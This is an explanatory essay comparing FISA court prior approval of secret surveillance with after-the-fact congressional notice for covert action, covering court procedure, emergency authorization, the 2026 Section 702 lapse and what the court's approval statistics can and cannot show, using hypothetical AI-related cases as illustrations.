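# Prior approval by a secret court or notice to legislators: the FISA court as a model for checking secret AI emergency action

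## What are the two ways of checking secret government action?

When a government acts in secret, the usual ways of holding officials to account fail or come years late. People cannot sue over a wiretap they don't know about, and voters cannot object to an operation abroad they have never heard of. American law has two substitutes for these checks. For most foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires the government to get an order from a court that meets in secret, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court. For covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad in which the government hides its role, the president must inform certain members of Congress but does not need their consent.

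A hypothetical case shows the difference. Intelligence officials tell the president one evening that an AI system in a foreign company's overseas data center is breaking into the controls of American power stations, and that the company will not shut it down. The president wants an agency to disable the system that night without revealing who did it.

Suppose the law required a judge's approval for this. (It does not. The FISA court rules on surveillance and searches, and whether a court could lawfully approve anything more is a separate question.) A government lawyer would apply to the judge that evening. The judge and a few court staff would learn of the plan before anything happened, but the company would not. If the judge refused, the agency could not lawfully go ahead, though the government could appeal.

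Under current covert action law, the president would sign a written determination, known as a finding, and report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the agency acted. If he thought the matter too sensitive for the full committees, he could tell eight congressional leaders instead. In an exceptional case, he could tell nobody in Congress until the system was down. Legislators might object in any of these cases, but an objection would not bind him, because the U.S. Code expressly does not require the committees to approve an intelligence activity before it starts.

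Prior approval means the government may not act until a judge has authorized the action. After-the-fact notice means the government tells selected legislators about a secret action once it has begun or ended, without needing their consent.

### Why Congress created the FISA court

For decades before 1978, presidents and their attorneys general decided for themselves when national security justified a wiretap. The Senate's Church Committee, chaired by Frank Church, investigated the results in 1975 and 1976. According to the Senate's summary, the committee interviewed some 800 witnesses, reviewed 110,000 documents and found "intelligence excesses" under presidents of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency into the early 1970s. The committee mainly blamed a failure to apply the Constitution's checks and balances to the intelligence agencies.

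The Church Committee's volume on domestic spying, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that agencies had investigated many Americans whom nobody suspected of a crime, and had regularly collected personal and political information that served no legitimate government interest. Much of the volume concerned COINTELPRO, an FBI campaign against domestic political groups. The agencies' methods included illegal electronic surveillance, mail opening and break-ins, according to AARC's archive listing for the volume.

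By then, the U.S. Supreme Court had already ruled on part of the problem. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), which lawyers call the *Keith* case after the trial judge, the Court considered the president's power to authorize electronic surveillance in "internal security matters" without asking a judge first. The government had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with dynamiting a CIA office. When the defendants asked for the surveillance records, the Nixon administration conceded that it had wiretapped without a warrant.

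The Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, requires prior judicial approval for domestic security surveillance of this type. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official syllabus, the government's duty to protect domestic security must be weighed against the danger that unreasonable surveillance poses to privacy and free expression, and the executive branch cannot do that weighing alone because it lacks the detachment of a neutral magistrate. The Court also found that a warrant procedure would not frustrate the legitimate purposes of the searches. It rejected the government's argument that security matters were "too subtle and complex for judicial evaluation", in a passage quoted in Princeton University's *United States v. United States District Court*. A government that wanted to act secretly against an AI system would very probably make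 the same argument.

In the *Keith* opinion, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the case required "no judgment" on the president's power to watch foreign powers, at home or abroad. According to Chanrobles' *Warrantless National Security Electronic Surveillance*, the opinion also clearly suggested that the Court would accept a different standard of probable cause if Congress wrote one for national security cases. To show probable cause for a warrant, the government needs facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the law's requirements are met.

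FISA gives the judge a legal standard to apply. In an ordinary criminal case the judge asks about evidence of a crime, but for a traditional FISA order the judge asks whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Congress chose to require a judge's approval for foreign intelligence surveillance after reading the Church Committee's findings, although the Supreme Court had not ordered it to. Congress did not choose to require a judge's approval for covert action.

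### Who sits on the court

The FISA court has eleven part-time judges. Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* (2023), the Chief Justice of the United States publicly designates them from among the federal district (trial) judges in at least seven of the country's judicial circuits. Each serves for at most seven years and cannot serve a second term. The court began with seven judges, and Congress raised the number to eleven in 2001, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*.

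All eleven judges already hold ordinary judgeships, for which they were nominated by a president and confirmed by the Senate. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's public account of its work, one judge is on duty in Washington each week and at least three must live in the area, so that a judge is always available for emergency applications. Terms are staggered, and one to three judges typically leave each year. The court's *Current and Past Members* (2026) lists Carl Nichols, a district judge in Washington, as presiding judge since 19 May 2026.

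The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review hears the government's appeals when a FISA court judge turns an application down. The Chief Justice chooses its three judges from the district courts and courts of appeals. If the government loses again, it can take the case to the Supreme Court. The Court of Review did not need to meet until 2002, twenty-four years after Congress created it.

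Both courts work mostly *ex parte*, which means that they hear only the government's side. A judge who considers a search warrant in an ordinary criminal case also hears only the government, since a suspect who knew of the search could hide the evidence. Under FISA, however, the secrecy usually lasts. Donohue (2021), in *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, counts more than 14,000 orders but only one public opinion between 1978 and 2001.

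The court's work has since spread well beyond individual wiretaps. Congress added physical searches in the 1990s, then access to business records and to data about who is contacting whom. In 2008 it added Section 702, under which the court approves yearly rules for targeting foreigners abroad but does not approve each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 but collection continued, because the law allows it until the court's latest yearly approval, given in March, expires. Donohue judges that Congress in 1978 did not envision the court's present role.

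Prior approval is also weak because a judge can refuse only what the government brings to court. Congress had made FISA the sole route for foreign intelligence surveillance inside the country, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Bush administration set up STELLARWIND, a program that, according to Donohue, intercepted some telephone calls and internet communications entirely outside FISA. The Justice Department did not begin trying to fit parts of this collection under the statute until 2004.

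### What the covert action statute requires

Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets the rules for covert action. Congress enacted them in 1991 and has amended them several times. The president may authorize a covert action only after determining that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. This determination, called a finding, must be in writing and name every agency that will take a significant part. It cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorize a violation of the Constitution or any federal statute. No agency may spend money on the operation until the president has issued a finding.

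If there is no time to write a finding first, the president may decide without one, but someone must record the decision immediately and turn that record into a written finding within 48 hours. In the invented case, a decision at ten on Tuesday night would need a written finding by ten on Thursday night.

The statute then provides three ways to notify Congress. Ordinarily the president reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. Written notice has been required only since 2010. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which does research for members of Congress, cites observers who said that notices in an earlier period were oral, often cursory, and given to committee chairmen, ranking members and one or two senior staff.

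The president may limit notice to eight members of Congress if he determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access. These members, known as the Gang of Eight, are the chairmen and senior minority members of the two committees and the party leaders of both chambers. The president must give written reasons for the limit, and the other committee members are told that a finding exists and given a general description of it. Within 180 days, he must either give them access or submit a new statement explaining why he still will not. He must still notify the Gang of Eight in advance, because limiting who is told does not by itself permit delay.

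A separate paragraph of the statute covers delayed notice. If the president has given no prior notice by either route, he must fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he did not tell them earlier. The statute does not define "timely" in days, although it sets a 48-hour limit for the president's own paperwork. Notice before the action is therefore the rule, and later notice is allowed in exceptional cases. "After-the-fact" describes only that exception and some of what presidents have done in practice. For example, the Reagan administration, under an earlier version of the law, kept its arms sales to Iran from Congress until the press exposed them in 1986.

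The statute defines covert action as activities to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government does not intend its role to be apparent. The definition excludes intelligence gathering, traditional military activities and traditional law enforcement. Covert action can include cyber operations, so the statute would cover the attack on the foreign data center if an intelligence agency carried it out. It would probably not apply if the data center were in Ohio, and it would not apply if the armed forces carried out the attack and the government classed it as a traditional military activity.

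### Four measures for comparing them

A court and a congressional committee can be compared on four measures: when they check the action, whether they can stop it, what information they have, and how independent they are of the executive. Comparing them this way is more exact than judging which is "stronger" overall, which means little because the two bodies are so different.

Both methods normally require the government to inform the court or legislators before it acts, and both make an exception for emergencies. In an emergency, FISA allows the Attorney General to start surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days. The exception for covert action sets no fixed deadline for notifying legislators, and they cannot refuse the action once they are told.

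The methods differ most in this power. A FISA court judge who denies an application must write down the reasons, and no other judge sitting alone may then hear the same application, so the government cannot try again with a more sympathetic judge. Legislators can complain to the president in private. Congress as a whole can also bar agencies from spending on an intelligence activity by denying it money. But passing a spending law takes at least weeks, and the operation in the invented case would be over by Wednesday morning.

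The information each check receives is harder to compare. The judge receives a detailed application, can demand more facts and can hold a hearing, but almost always hears only from the government. The intelligence committees have a right to ask for any material on a covert action, including its legal basis, subject to the protection of sources and other exceptionally sensitive matters. Both therefore rely heavily on what the executive branch tells them. Congress also receives copies of the court's significant opinions.

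Independence means that the executive cannot choose, reward or remove the person doing the checking. FISA court judges keep their life-tenured posts whatever they decide, and the Chief Justice assigns them to the court, though that arrangement has critics. Legislators answer to voters, and many belong to the president's party. The Gang of Eight partly offsets this party loyalty because it consists of four pairs, each with one majority and one minority member. In a two-party Congress, four of the eight therefore always come from the party that does not hold the White House.

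## How does the FISA court decide an application?

FISA court judges decide most applications on paper in a weekly cycle, and the government usually learns the judge's view before it files the final version. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described this routine in two letters to senior members of Congress. He noted that the court's practices had changed over the years, but the main steps also appear in the statute and the court's rules.

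Suppose FBI agents in Seattle suspect that an American citizen who works as an engineer at an AI company is copying model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) for a foreign intelligence service. They want to read his email and listen to his calls.

### From the field office to the court

The application starts with what the agents know, which might be a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer, some large file transfers at night and an unexplained payment. FBI policy requires one of them, the case agent, to make sure that every factual statement is "scrupulously accurate", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases. The application must also contain every material fact. The court's rules do not define "material", but FBI guidance counts a fact as material if it is relevant to the judge's decision on probable cause. The case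 agent therefore largely decides which facts reach everyone who later reviews the application, including the judge.

Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence draft the application. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, a federal officer must make it in writing and under oath. The application must identify or describe the target and give the facts behind the belief that the target is an agent of a foreign power. It must also give the facts behind the belief that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each phone line or email account to be monitored. It must disclose earlier applications involving the same people or places and propose minimization procedures, which are rules limiting what the government collects, keeps and shares about Americans.

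A senior official must then certify that the information sought is foreign intelligence, that getting it is "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it. Until October 2001, getting foreign intelligence had to be "the purpose". The president's national security adviser can make the certification, as can several officials the president has designated, including the Secretary of State and the director of the FBI.

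Congress added several requirements in 2024. If the target is a "United States person" (mainly a citizen or permanent resident), the application must now summarize the investigative techniques the government has already tried. The applicant must include any information that might count in the target's favor, and must certify that the government's lawyers know of anything that might reasonably cast doubt on the application. The application must also clearly label any material from the press or a political organization and explain how investigators corroborated it.

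The lawyers first send the court a near-final draft without the officials' signatures, known as a proposed application or "read copy". The Attorney General must then approve the application after finding that it meets the statute's requirements. Rule 9(a) of the court's 2010 rules of procedure, which Walton attached to his letter, requires the lawyers to submit the draft at least seven calendar days before the government wants a judge to consider the matter. The court can allow less time, and the deadline does not apply after an emergency authorization. The court's earlier rules set the same deadline (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2006), and the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) describes the requirement as still in force.

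### The week before the ruling

A lawyer on the court's own staff reads the draft first and checks it against the statute. The staff lawyers speak with the Justice Department every day on secure telephones to ask about facts and law. In the engineer's case, one of them might ask how the FBI knows that he, and not someone he lives with, uses a particular account. The lawyer then writes an analysis for the judge on duty that week, listing the application's weaknesses. The lawyer may also recommend that the judge require more facts, shorten the surveillance or make the government report back on it. The court keeps the analysis and the judge's notes, so that whoever considers a renewal can see what worried the first judge.

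The judge reads both documents and forms a preliminary view. He or she may be ready to approve the application without a hearing, or may want conditions, more information or a chance to question the government in person. The staff lawyer tells the government, which can then change the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it. According to Walton, the government sometimes drops an application after learning that the judge would refuse it, and such cases are not included in the Attorney General's yearly count of final applications.

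If there is a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application attends, along with an official from the agency who knows the facts. The judge may take testimony under oath. How often hearings take place depends on the cases and partly on the judge, since some judges like hearings more than others.

Unusual applications take longer. Under Rule 11, the government must tell the court in writing when a matter raises a new issue of technology or law, and must explain any new surveillance technique, its probable use and the legal questions it raises. The presiding judge may give a complex case to a judge outside the weekly rota, often with more written argument and more time. An application to monitor the engineer's phone would be routine, but a request to use a method the court had never seen would require the written explanation.

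The government must submit the signed final application by 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the day it wants a decision, and must point out every change from the draft. The judge can still rewrite the proposed order or add a supplemental order that imposes reporting duties.

### What the judge must find

The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* lists the findings for electronic surveillance, and a parallel section covers physical searches. The judge must find that:

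- a federal officer made the application and the Attorney General approved it;
- the facts submitted give probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each phone line, account or place the government wants to monitor;
- the minimization procedures meet the statute's definition;
- the application contains all the required statements and certifications and, if the target is an American, the certifications are not "clearly erroneous".

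A judge who makes these findings "shall" issue an order, as requested or with changes. The statute does not let the judge refuse on the grounds that the surveillance seems unwise or the diplomatic risk too high.

The judge tests the evidence when making the second finding. The judge may consider the target's past conduct as well as present activities, and may demand more information. An American cannot count as an agent of a foreign power solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, so an article by the engineer praising the foreign government would not be enough. If the FBI wants the engineer's work phone, personal phone and two email accounts, the application needs facts about all four as well as probable cause about the engineer.

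The judge largely accepts the official's certification that the surveillance is needed. For a foreign target, the judge checks only that the certification is complete. For an American, the judge can reject it only if it is clearly erroneous. A court built on this model for AI emergencies would look closely at whether the government had identified the right system, but much less closely at whether it needed to shut that system down.

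An order against an American lasts 90 days, or less if the surveillance achieves its purpose sooner. Orders against foreign powers and their foreign agents can last a year. Congress raised the limit on first orders against foreign agents from 120 days to a year in 2024. To continue the surveillance after an order expires, the government must file a new application. If the target is an American, the new application must now summarize the foreign intelligence the surveillance has produced or explain why there is none. It also goes back to the judge who issued the original order, where practicable. The judge can then compare what the government predicted with what it found.

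### Hearing only the government

Walton compared the court's closed procedure to how other federal courts handle search warrants and criminal wiretaps. The comparison is fair up to the point when the judge signs, because those judges also hear only the government, and federal prosecutors also send them draft wiretap applications before final ones.

The two procedures differ a great deal after the signature. Police who search a house normally leave a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. In a criminal wiretap, the judge normally has the target notified within 90 days after the tap ends. If prosecutors bring charges, the defense can usually read the officer's sworn statement and argue in open court that it left out important facts or fell short of probable cause. Many defendants plead guilty without trying this, but an officer writing such a statement knows that an opposing lawyer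 may later read it.

Most FISA targets never learn of the order. The government must notify a target only if it intends to use the surveillance, or evidence derived from it, against him in a trial or other official proceeding. He can then ask the trial court to exclude the evidence by arguing that the government obtained it unlawfully or did not follow the order. But if the Attorney General swears that disclosure or an open hearing would harm national security, the trial judge reviews the application in private, without the defense. Defense lawyers therefore rarely see what the FBI told the FISA court.

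Few cases get that far. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it meant to use certain FISA information, up from two in 2024. Orders for electronic surveillance targeted between 500 and 999 people in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. These figures cover different groups, because a prosecution can come years after the surveillance, but they suggest that most targets never find out about the surveillance.

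Appeals from the FISA court to the Court of Review are usually against refusals, because a target who does not know about an order cannot appeal it and the government has no reason to appeal an order it asked for. The Court of Review's three judges can correct a mistaken refusal, but probably nobody will ask them to correct a mistaken approval.

Companies are a partial exception, since they know about the orders they must carry out. In 2007 the government directed Yahoo to help with surveillance under a temporary law that preceded Section 702, and Yahoo refused. The court took written arguments from both sides and ruled for the government in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and lost. When Walton wrote in July 2013, this was the only time a private party had contested the substance of a government directive before the court. No company had challenged an order for business records, although the statute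 allowed it.

Since 2015 the court has had a formal way to appoint an amicus, a security-cleared outsider who assists it in some cases. A 2024 provision in the U.S. Code entitles twelve members of Congress to attend any proceeding of the FISA court or the Court of Review: the party leaders of both chambers, and the senior member from each party on each chamber's intelligence and judiciary committees. Each may send up to two staff members instead. The provision doesn't mention a right to speak, so their presence does not make the process adversarial.

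### Emergency authorization

Suppose the agents learn on a Friday evening that the engineer is flying abroad on Sunday. They cannot wait a week. Emergency authorization lets the government start at once, in these steps set out by the U.S. Code:

1. The Attorney General reasonably determines that surveillance must begin before the government could obtain an order with due diligence, and that the facts would support an ordinary order.
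2. When authorizing the surveillance, the Attorney General or a representative informs a FISA court judge of the decision. This is usually described as a call to the judge. It gives the judge notice and does not ask for permission.
3. The surveillance begins, under the usual minimization procedures.
4. The government applies to the court as soon as practicable, and at most seven days after the Attorney General's authorization. The judge must make the same findings as in any other case.
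5. If no judge has approved the surveillance, it must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when a judge refuses the application or when the seven days run out, whichever comes first.

If the Attorney General authorized surveillance of the engineer at six on Friday evening, the application would be due by six the following Friday. By then the engineer would have been abroad for five days, and the FBI could have recorded a week of his calls.

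If the court refuses an application, the government may not use information from the surveillance as evidence or disclose it in any proceeding before a court, grand jury, agency or legislative committee. Federal officials also may not use or disclose information about an American in any other way without that person's consent. The Attorney General can lift this second ban if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. The statute has no such ban for information about foreigners. The Attorney General, who authorized the surveillance, is also responsible for assessing whether officials obey the bans.

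These rules discourage careless authorizations because the government risks losing what it gathered. They work because information can be kept out of a courtroom or an investigator's file. But they cannot restore the privacy the engineer lost that week, and a similar penalty would do little to discourage an action taken solely for its immediate physical effect.

Congress has lengthened the deadline twice. Under the 1978 law, the government had 24 hours to apply. Congress raised this to 72 hours on 28 December 2001, less than four months after the September 11 attacks, and then to seven days on 10 July 2008. The longer deadline gives lawyers more time to check the facts and write a complete application, but it also lets surveillance run seven times as long as in 1978 before a judge must receive the application.

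A separate emergency rule, added in 2015, applies when a foreigner whom an agency is lawfully monitoring abroad turns up in the United States. The agency may keep monitoring the person for up to 72 hours if its head reasonably determines that a gap would threaten someone's life or safety. The agency head must promptly notify the Attorney General and ask for emergency authorization.

The president, acting through the Attorney General, can authorize some surveillance inside the country for up to a year without a court order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). This power covers communications carried entirely on channels that only foreign powers use, and technical signals from property those powers openly control. The Attorney General must certify under oath that there is no substantial likelihood of picking up an American's communications.

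### Section 702: approving the rules once a year

Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a yearly certification for a category of intelligence, along with procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. Agency staff then pick the targets, who must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. No judge considers whether a particular target is an agent of a foreign power.

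The categories the court approves are broad. *Feds Say Surveillance Court Cleared Latest FISA Certifications* (Lotshaw, 2025) reports approvals covering international terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments. According to ODNI, the court approved another category, the international drug trade, in April 2025.

The judge checks that the certification is complete and that the procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In 2013, Walton wrote that the government usually filed a draft about a month before the final version, that several staff lawyers reviewed it, and that the statute then gave the judge 30 days. The judge had to write an opinion explaining any approval. If the procedures fell short, the court would order the government either to correct them within 30 days or to stop the collection or not begin it.

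Here the judge examines the rules more closely than in a routine application, but learns far less about how they apply to any one person. The government had an estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, several hundred times the number of people it targeted with traditional orders for electronic surveillance. So court approval can mean either that a judge examined the evidence against one engineer, or that a judge approved a procedure that an analyst later used to choose one target among hundreds of thousands.

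### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House voted 198 to 218 against a short extension. Collection continues under a court approval that dates from 17 March 2026 and lasts until 17 March 2027. The government's existing directives to companies also stay in force until they expire.

The government had not published the March ruling by late October, although the legal deadline for releasing it or a summary passed on 13 September. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press accounts that the court found fault with filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approval and record-keeping the law requires. The court reportedly ordered the government to rebuild the filters but approved another year of collection, and the Justice Department appealed. If the accounts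 are right, the yearly review found a serious problem without interrupting the program.

Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by November 2026, when Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reviewed the dispute. The House had passed an extension to 2029 in April, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 in June against taking it up. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that renewal that year would have to be attached to a larger bill. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the communications collected, but he still wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies stopped cooperating.

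Companies that refused to comply with Section 702 directives after the law lapsed would probably lose in court. McDaniel (2026) found in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides of the dispute expected such challenges to fail, though some lawmakers feared a long interruption while judges considered them. The FISA court set a precedent in 2008, when it held that it could still enforce directives issued under the expired law that preceded Section 702.

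If the approval runs out in March 2027 without a new law, the government will generally need an individual order under the traditional standard for each target it now covers under the yearly rules. Many of those targets would be hard to fit within that standard, and the number of applications could overwhelm the court's eleven part-time judges. Shortly before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service.

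## What do the court's approval rates show?

The FISA court approves almost every application the government formally files, but nobody can tell from that alone how carefully its judges read them. Critics who call the court a "rubber stamp" usually cite about 33,900 applications and 11 denials from 1979 to 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%.

Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists 18,742 approvals from 1979 to 2004 and four rejections, all in 2003. Over the same period, the court required changes to fewer than 200 applications before approving them, almost all in 2003 and 2004. If these numbers are right, the court rejected no applications in its first 24 years.

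Counts like these come from Justice Department reports. The U.S. Code's *Report to Administrative Office of the United States Court and to Congress* (2017) requires the Attorney General to state every April how many applications the government made in the previous year and how many orders the court granted, modified or denied. Since 2015 the courts have also had to publish their own figures, which appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* and give a very different picture of the court from the Justice Department's.

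### Two official counts of one year

For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice reports 254 final applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. Of these, 250 included requests for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified the proposed order in eight, or about 3%.

The Administrative Office counts 257 proposed applications of the same types. By its figures, which the Justice Department reprints beside its own, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court therefore changed or refused 100, about 39%.

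Both counts can be accurate because they measure different stages of the weekly cycle. The Justice Department counts what happens to the signed final application, after the government has made the changes the judge wanted. The Administrative Office also counts changes the government made to the draft in response to the judge's review. Its total includes every signed application, plus any draft the government abandoned after learning that the judge would refuse it. This probably explains why the totals differ, since 254 final applications and three abandoned drafts make 257.

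Take the imaginary AI engineer again. The FBI wants to monitor his two phones and two email accounts for 90 days. Here is how each office would record four possible outcomes:

| What happens after the judge reads the draft | Justice Department | Administrative Office |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports monitoring only three of the four phones and accounts, so the government drops the fourth and files | Approved, no modification | Denied in part |
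| The judge will allow only 45 days, so the government shortens the order and files | Approved, no modification | Modified |
| The judge would refuse, so the government files nothing | Not counted | Denied |
| The judge doubts that the engineer uses one account, so the agents add evidence and the order stays the same | Approved, no modification | Granted |

In the last case the judge's question improved the application, yet neither office would record a change. The Administrative Office explained why in its first report, for 2015. The court had previously told Congress about all matters in which its questions led to substantive changes, either in the information the government provided or in the powers granted. The 2015 law requires a count only of changes to orders, so the published figures leave out cases in which the government just had to supply more facts. The court therefore affects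 more than 39% of applications, but outsiders can't tell how many more.

Some applications never reach either count because officials expect a refusal and don't draft them.

### The figures since 2015

The next table gives the Administrative Office's figures for electronic surveillance and physical searches. The office's headline totals also include business records and some other types of application, but the available 2025 figures cover surveillance and searches separately, so the table uses that basis for every year. The last column gives the share of decided applications that the court modified, denied in part or denied in full.

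| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full | Changed or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from 8 June) | 857 | 697 | 155 | included in "modified" | 5 | 19% |
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 26 | 8 | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 47 | 24 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 40 | 27 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 37 | 16 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 22 | 12 | 32% |
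| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 20 | 3 | 31% |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 16 | 7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 329 | 243 | 71 | 13 | 1 | 26% |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 39% |

One application was still awaiting a decision at the end of 2023, and another at the end of 2024.

Even by the courts' own count, full denials have never exceeded 2.5% of a year's applications. Applications have fallen by 83% since 2016. ODNI attributes swings in surveillance statistics to factors such as world events, new technology and changes in what the agencies want to collect, and says it often cannot disclose the reasons.

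The jump to 39% in 2025 has several possible explanations. A 2024 law lets first orders against foreign agents run for a year, so the government should need fewer renewals. Renewals probably need fewer changes than new applications because a judge has already settled the terms, so having fewer renewals would raise the share of changed applications even if the judges behaved as before. This can't explain the whole jump, because the number of applications that the court changed or refused also rose, from 79 to 100, while the total fell. The judges may have become stricter, or the drafts may have become worse. The 2024 law also required more information in each application, which may have given the judges more to correct.

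People disagreed about the 2017 figures in the same way. *U.S. Courts Release 2017 FISA Report* (2018), from the privacy group EPIC, cited a near doubling of partial denials and a near tripling of full denials in a year as evidence that scrutiny had "increased substantially". FPRI's *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018) cautioned that the raw numbers alone "offer little analytic insight".

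Even the approval rate for that year depends on what counts as an approval. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had approved 71% of applications in 2017, down from 79% in 2016. The 71% is the share of the 1,614 applications of all types that the court granted without any change. If modified and partial orders also count as approvals, the 2017 rate was 98%.

### What counts as a modification

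The Administrative Office gives four examples of changes that it counts as substantive modifications of an order:

- adding a duty to report back to the court, or altering one that the government proposed;
- changing how the order describes a target, a phone line or account, or property that agents may search;
- changing the minimization procedures;
- shortening some or all of the surveillance or searches.

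In 2015, removing a target, a phone line or a type of collection counted as a modification. Since 2016 the office has recorded it as a partial denial, which makes the newer figures somewhat more informative.

The public tables still do not separate the four types of modification. In the engineer's case, one judge might require the FBI to report after 30 days on whether he really uses an account, while another might cut the surveillance from 90 days to 30. The first change would hardly affect the FBI, but the second would force it to stop or apply again two months earlier. Each order would add one to the year's total, as would a single order with both changes. The 82 modifications in 2025 might therefore be mostly reporting duties or mostly serious cuts to surveillance.

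The annual reports describe a few cases in which the change was probably important. In three matters in 2017, the court told the government it was considering appointing an amicus to address a new or significant legal question, and the government then either dropped the proposed application or changed it so that the question no longer arose. The Administrative Office recorded one of these as a modification, one as a partial denial and one as a full denial. Its later reports mention four more such cases from 2018 to 2020 and none from 2021 to 2024. So a "modification" can mean that the government gave up a new legal claim, or that it agreed to send the judge another report.

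### Two courts with the same approval rate

A careful court and a careless one can have the same approval rate if the applications they receive differ in quality. For example, two courts might each receive 1,000 applications. In the first, government lawyers screen the applications thoroughly, so only ten fall short of the legal standard, and the judges reject all ten. In the second, the lawyers screen poorly and 200 fall short, but the judges reject only ten of them, so both courts approve 99 percent of applications.

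| | Careful court | Careless court |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that meet the standard | 990 | 800 |
| Applications that fall short | 10 | 200 |
| Defective applications refused | 10 | 10 |
| Defective applications approved | 0 | 190 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |

A short formula gives the same result. Let *d* be the share of applications that fall short of the legal standard and *c* the share of those that the judges refuse. If the judges never refuse a sound application, the approval rate is 1 − (*d* × *c*). This is 1 − (0.01 × 1) for the careful court and 1 − (0.20 × 0.05) for the careless court, and both equal 0.99. Many pairs of values give the same approval rate, so no one can work out *d* or *c* from that rate alone. The share of modified applications has the same weakness. It can rise because judges look harder or because lawyers submit worse drafts.

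Someone has to check the evidence behind the approvals to tell the two courts apart. An auditor who picked 50 approved applications at random from each court would expect to find no defective ones from the careful court and about ten from the careless one. Investigators have found serious defects in applications that the FISA court approved, and those findings are stronger evidence about its review than any approval rate.

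A court for AI emergencies would be even harder to judge by its approval rate. It might hear only five cases in ten years, and one refusal would then lower the rate from 100% to 80%. Congress would instead have to arrange for someone to examine the individual decisions afterwards.

### How critics and defenders read the numbers

Critics point out that the court seldom refuses the government, and in 2025 it refused only three of 257 proposals outright. They argue that if a judge hears only the government and almost never turns it down, the judge's signature makes secret surveillance look lawful without doing much to restrain it. They can accept the Administrative Office's figures and still object that the court seems to help the government write better applications. The judge and the court's lawyers tell the government what is wrong with a draft, the government repairs it, and some surveillance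 goes ahead in nearly every case.

Critics also object to how officials use such numbers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* quotes the FBI's director, Kash Patel, who told a hearing that the bureau's Section 702 searches were "over 99 percent compliant" and cited the court as his authority. But if the reports about the court's unpublished March 2026 ruling are right, the filters the court criticized kept some searches out of the logs, so auditors would not have seen them and Patel's percentage would not include them. The Justice Department's approval figures similarly omit abandoned drafts.

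Defenders reply that most of the court's influence comes before the final application. The Justice Department also argues this, saying that the Administrative Office's figures reflect a "robust interaction" between the government and the court. At a privacy conference on 30 March 2026, Judge James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021 and became its presiding judge, denied that it was a rubber stamp, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). He described the questions judges ask, such as how the government knows that a target, and not his wife, will use a computer. He said that the court requires changes to about 20% of applications before approving them.

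Boasberg's figure is close to the share of applications listed as "modified", which was about 21% in 2016, 2018, 2023 and 2024. It is lower than the total share changed or refused in those years, and much lower than the 39% for 2025. He was defending a court on which he had served, but his account of the judges' questions is consistent with the official figures and with what Walton told Congress in 2013.

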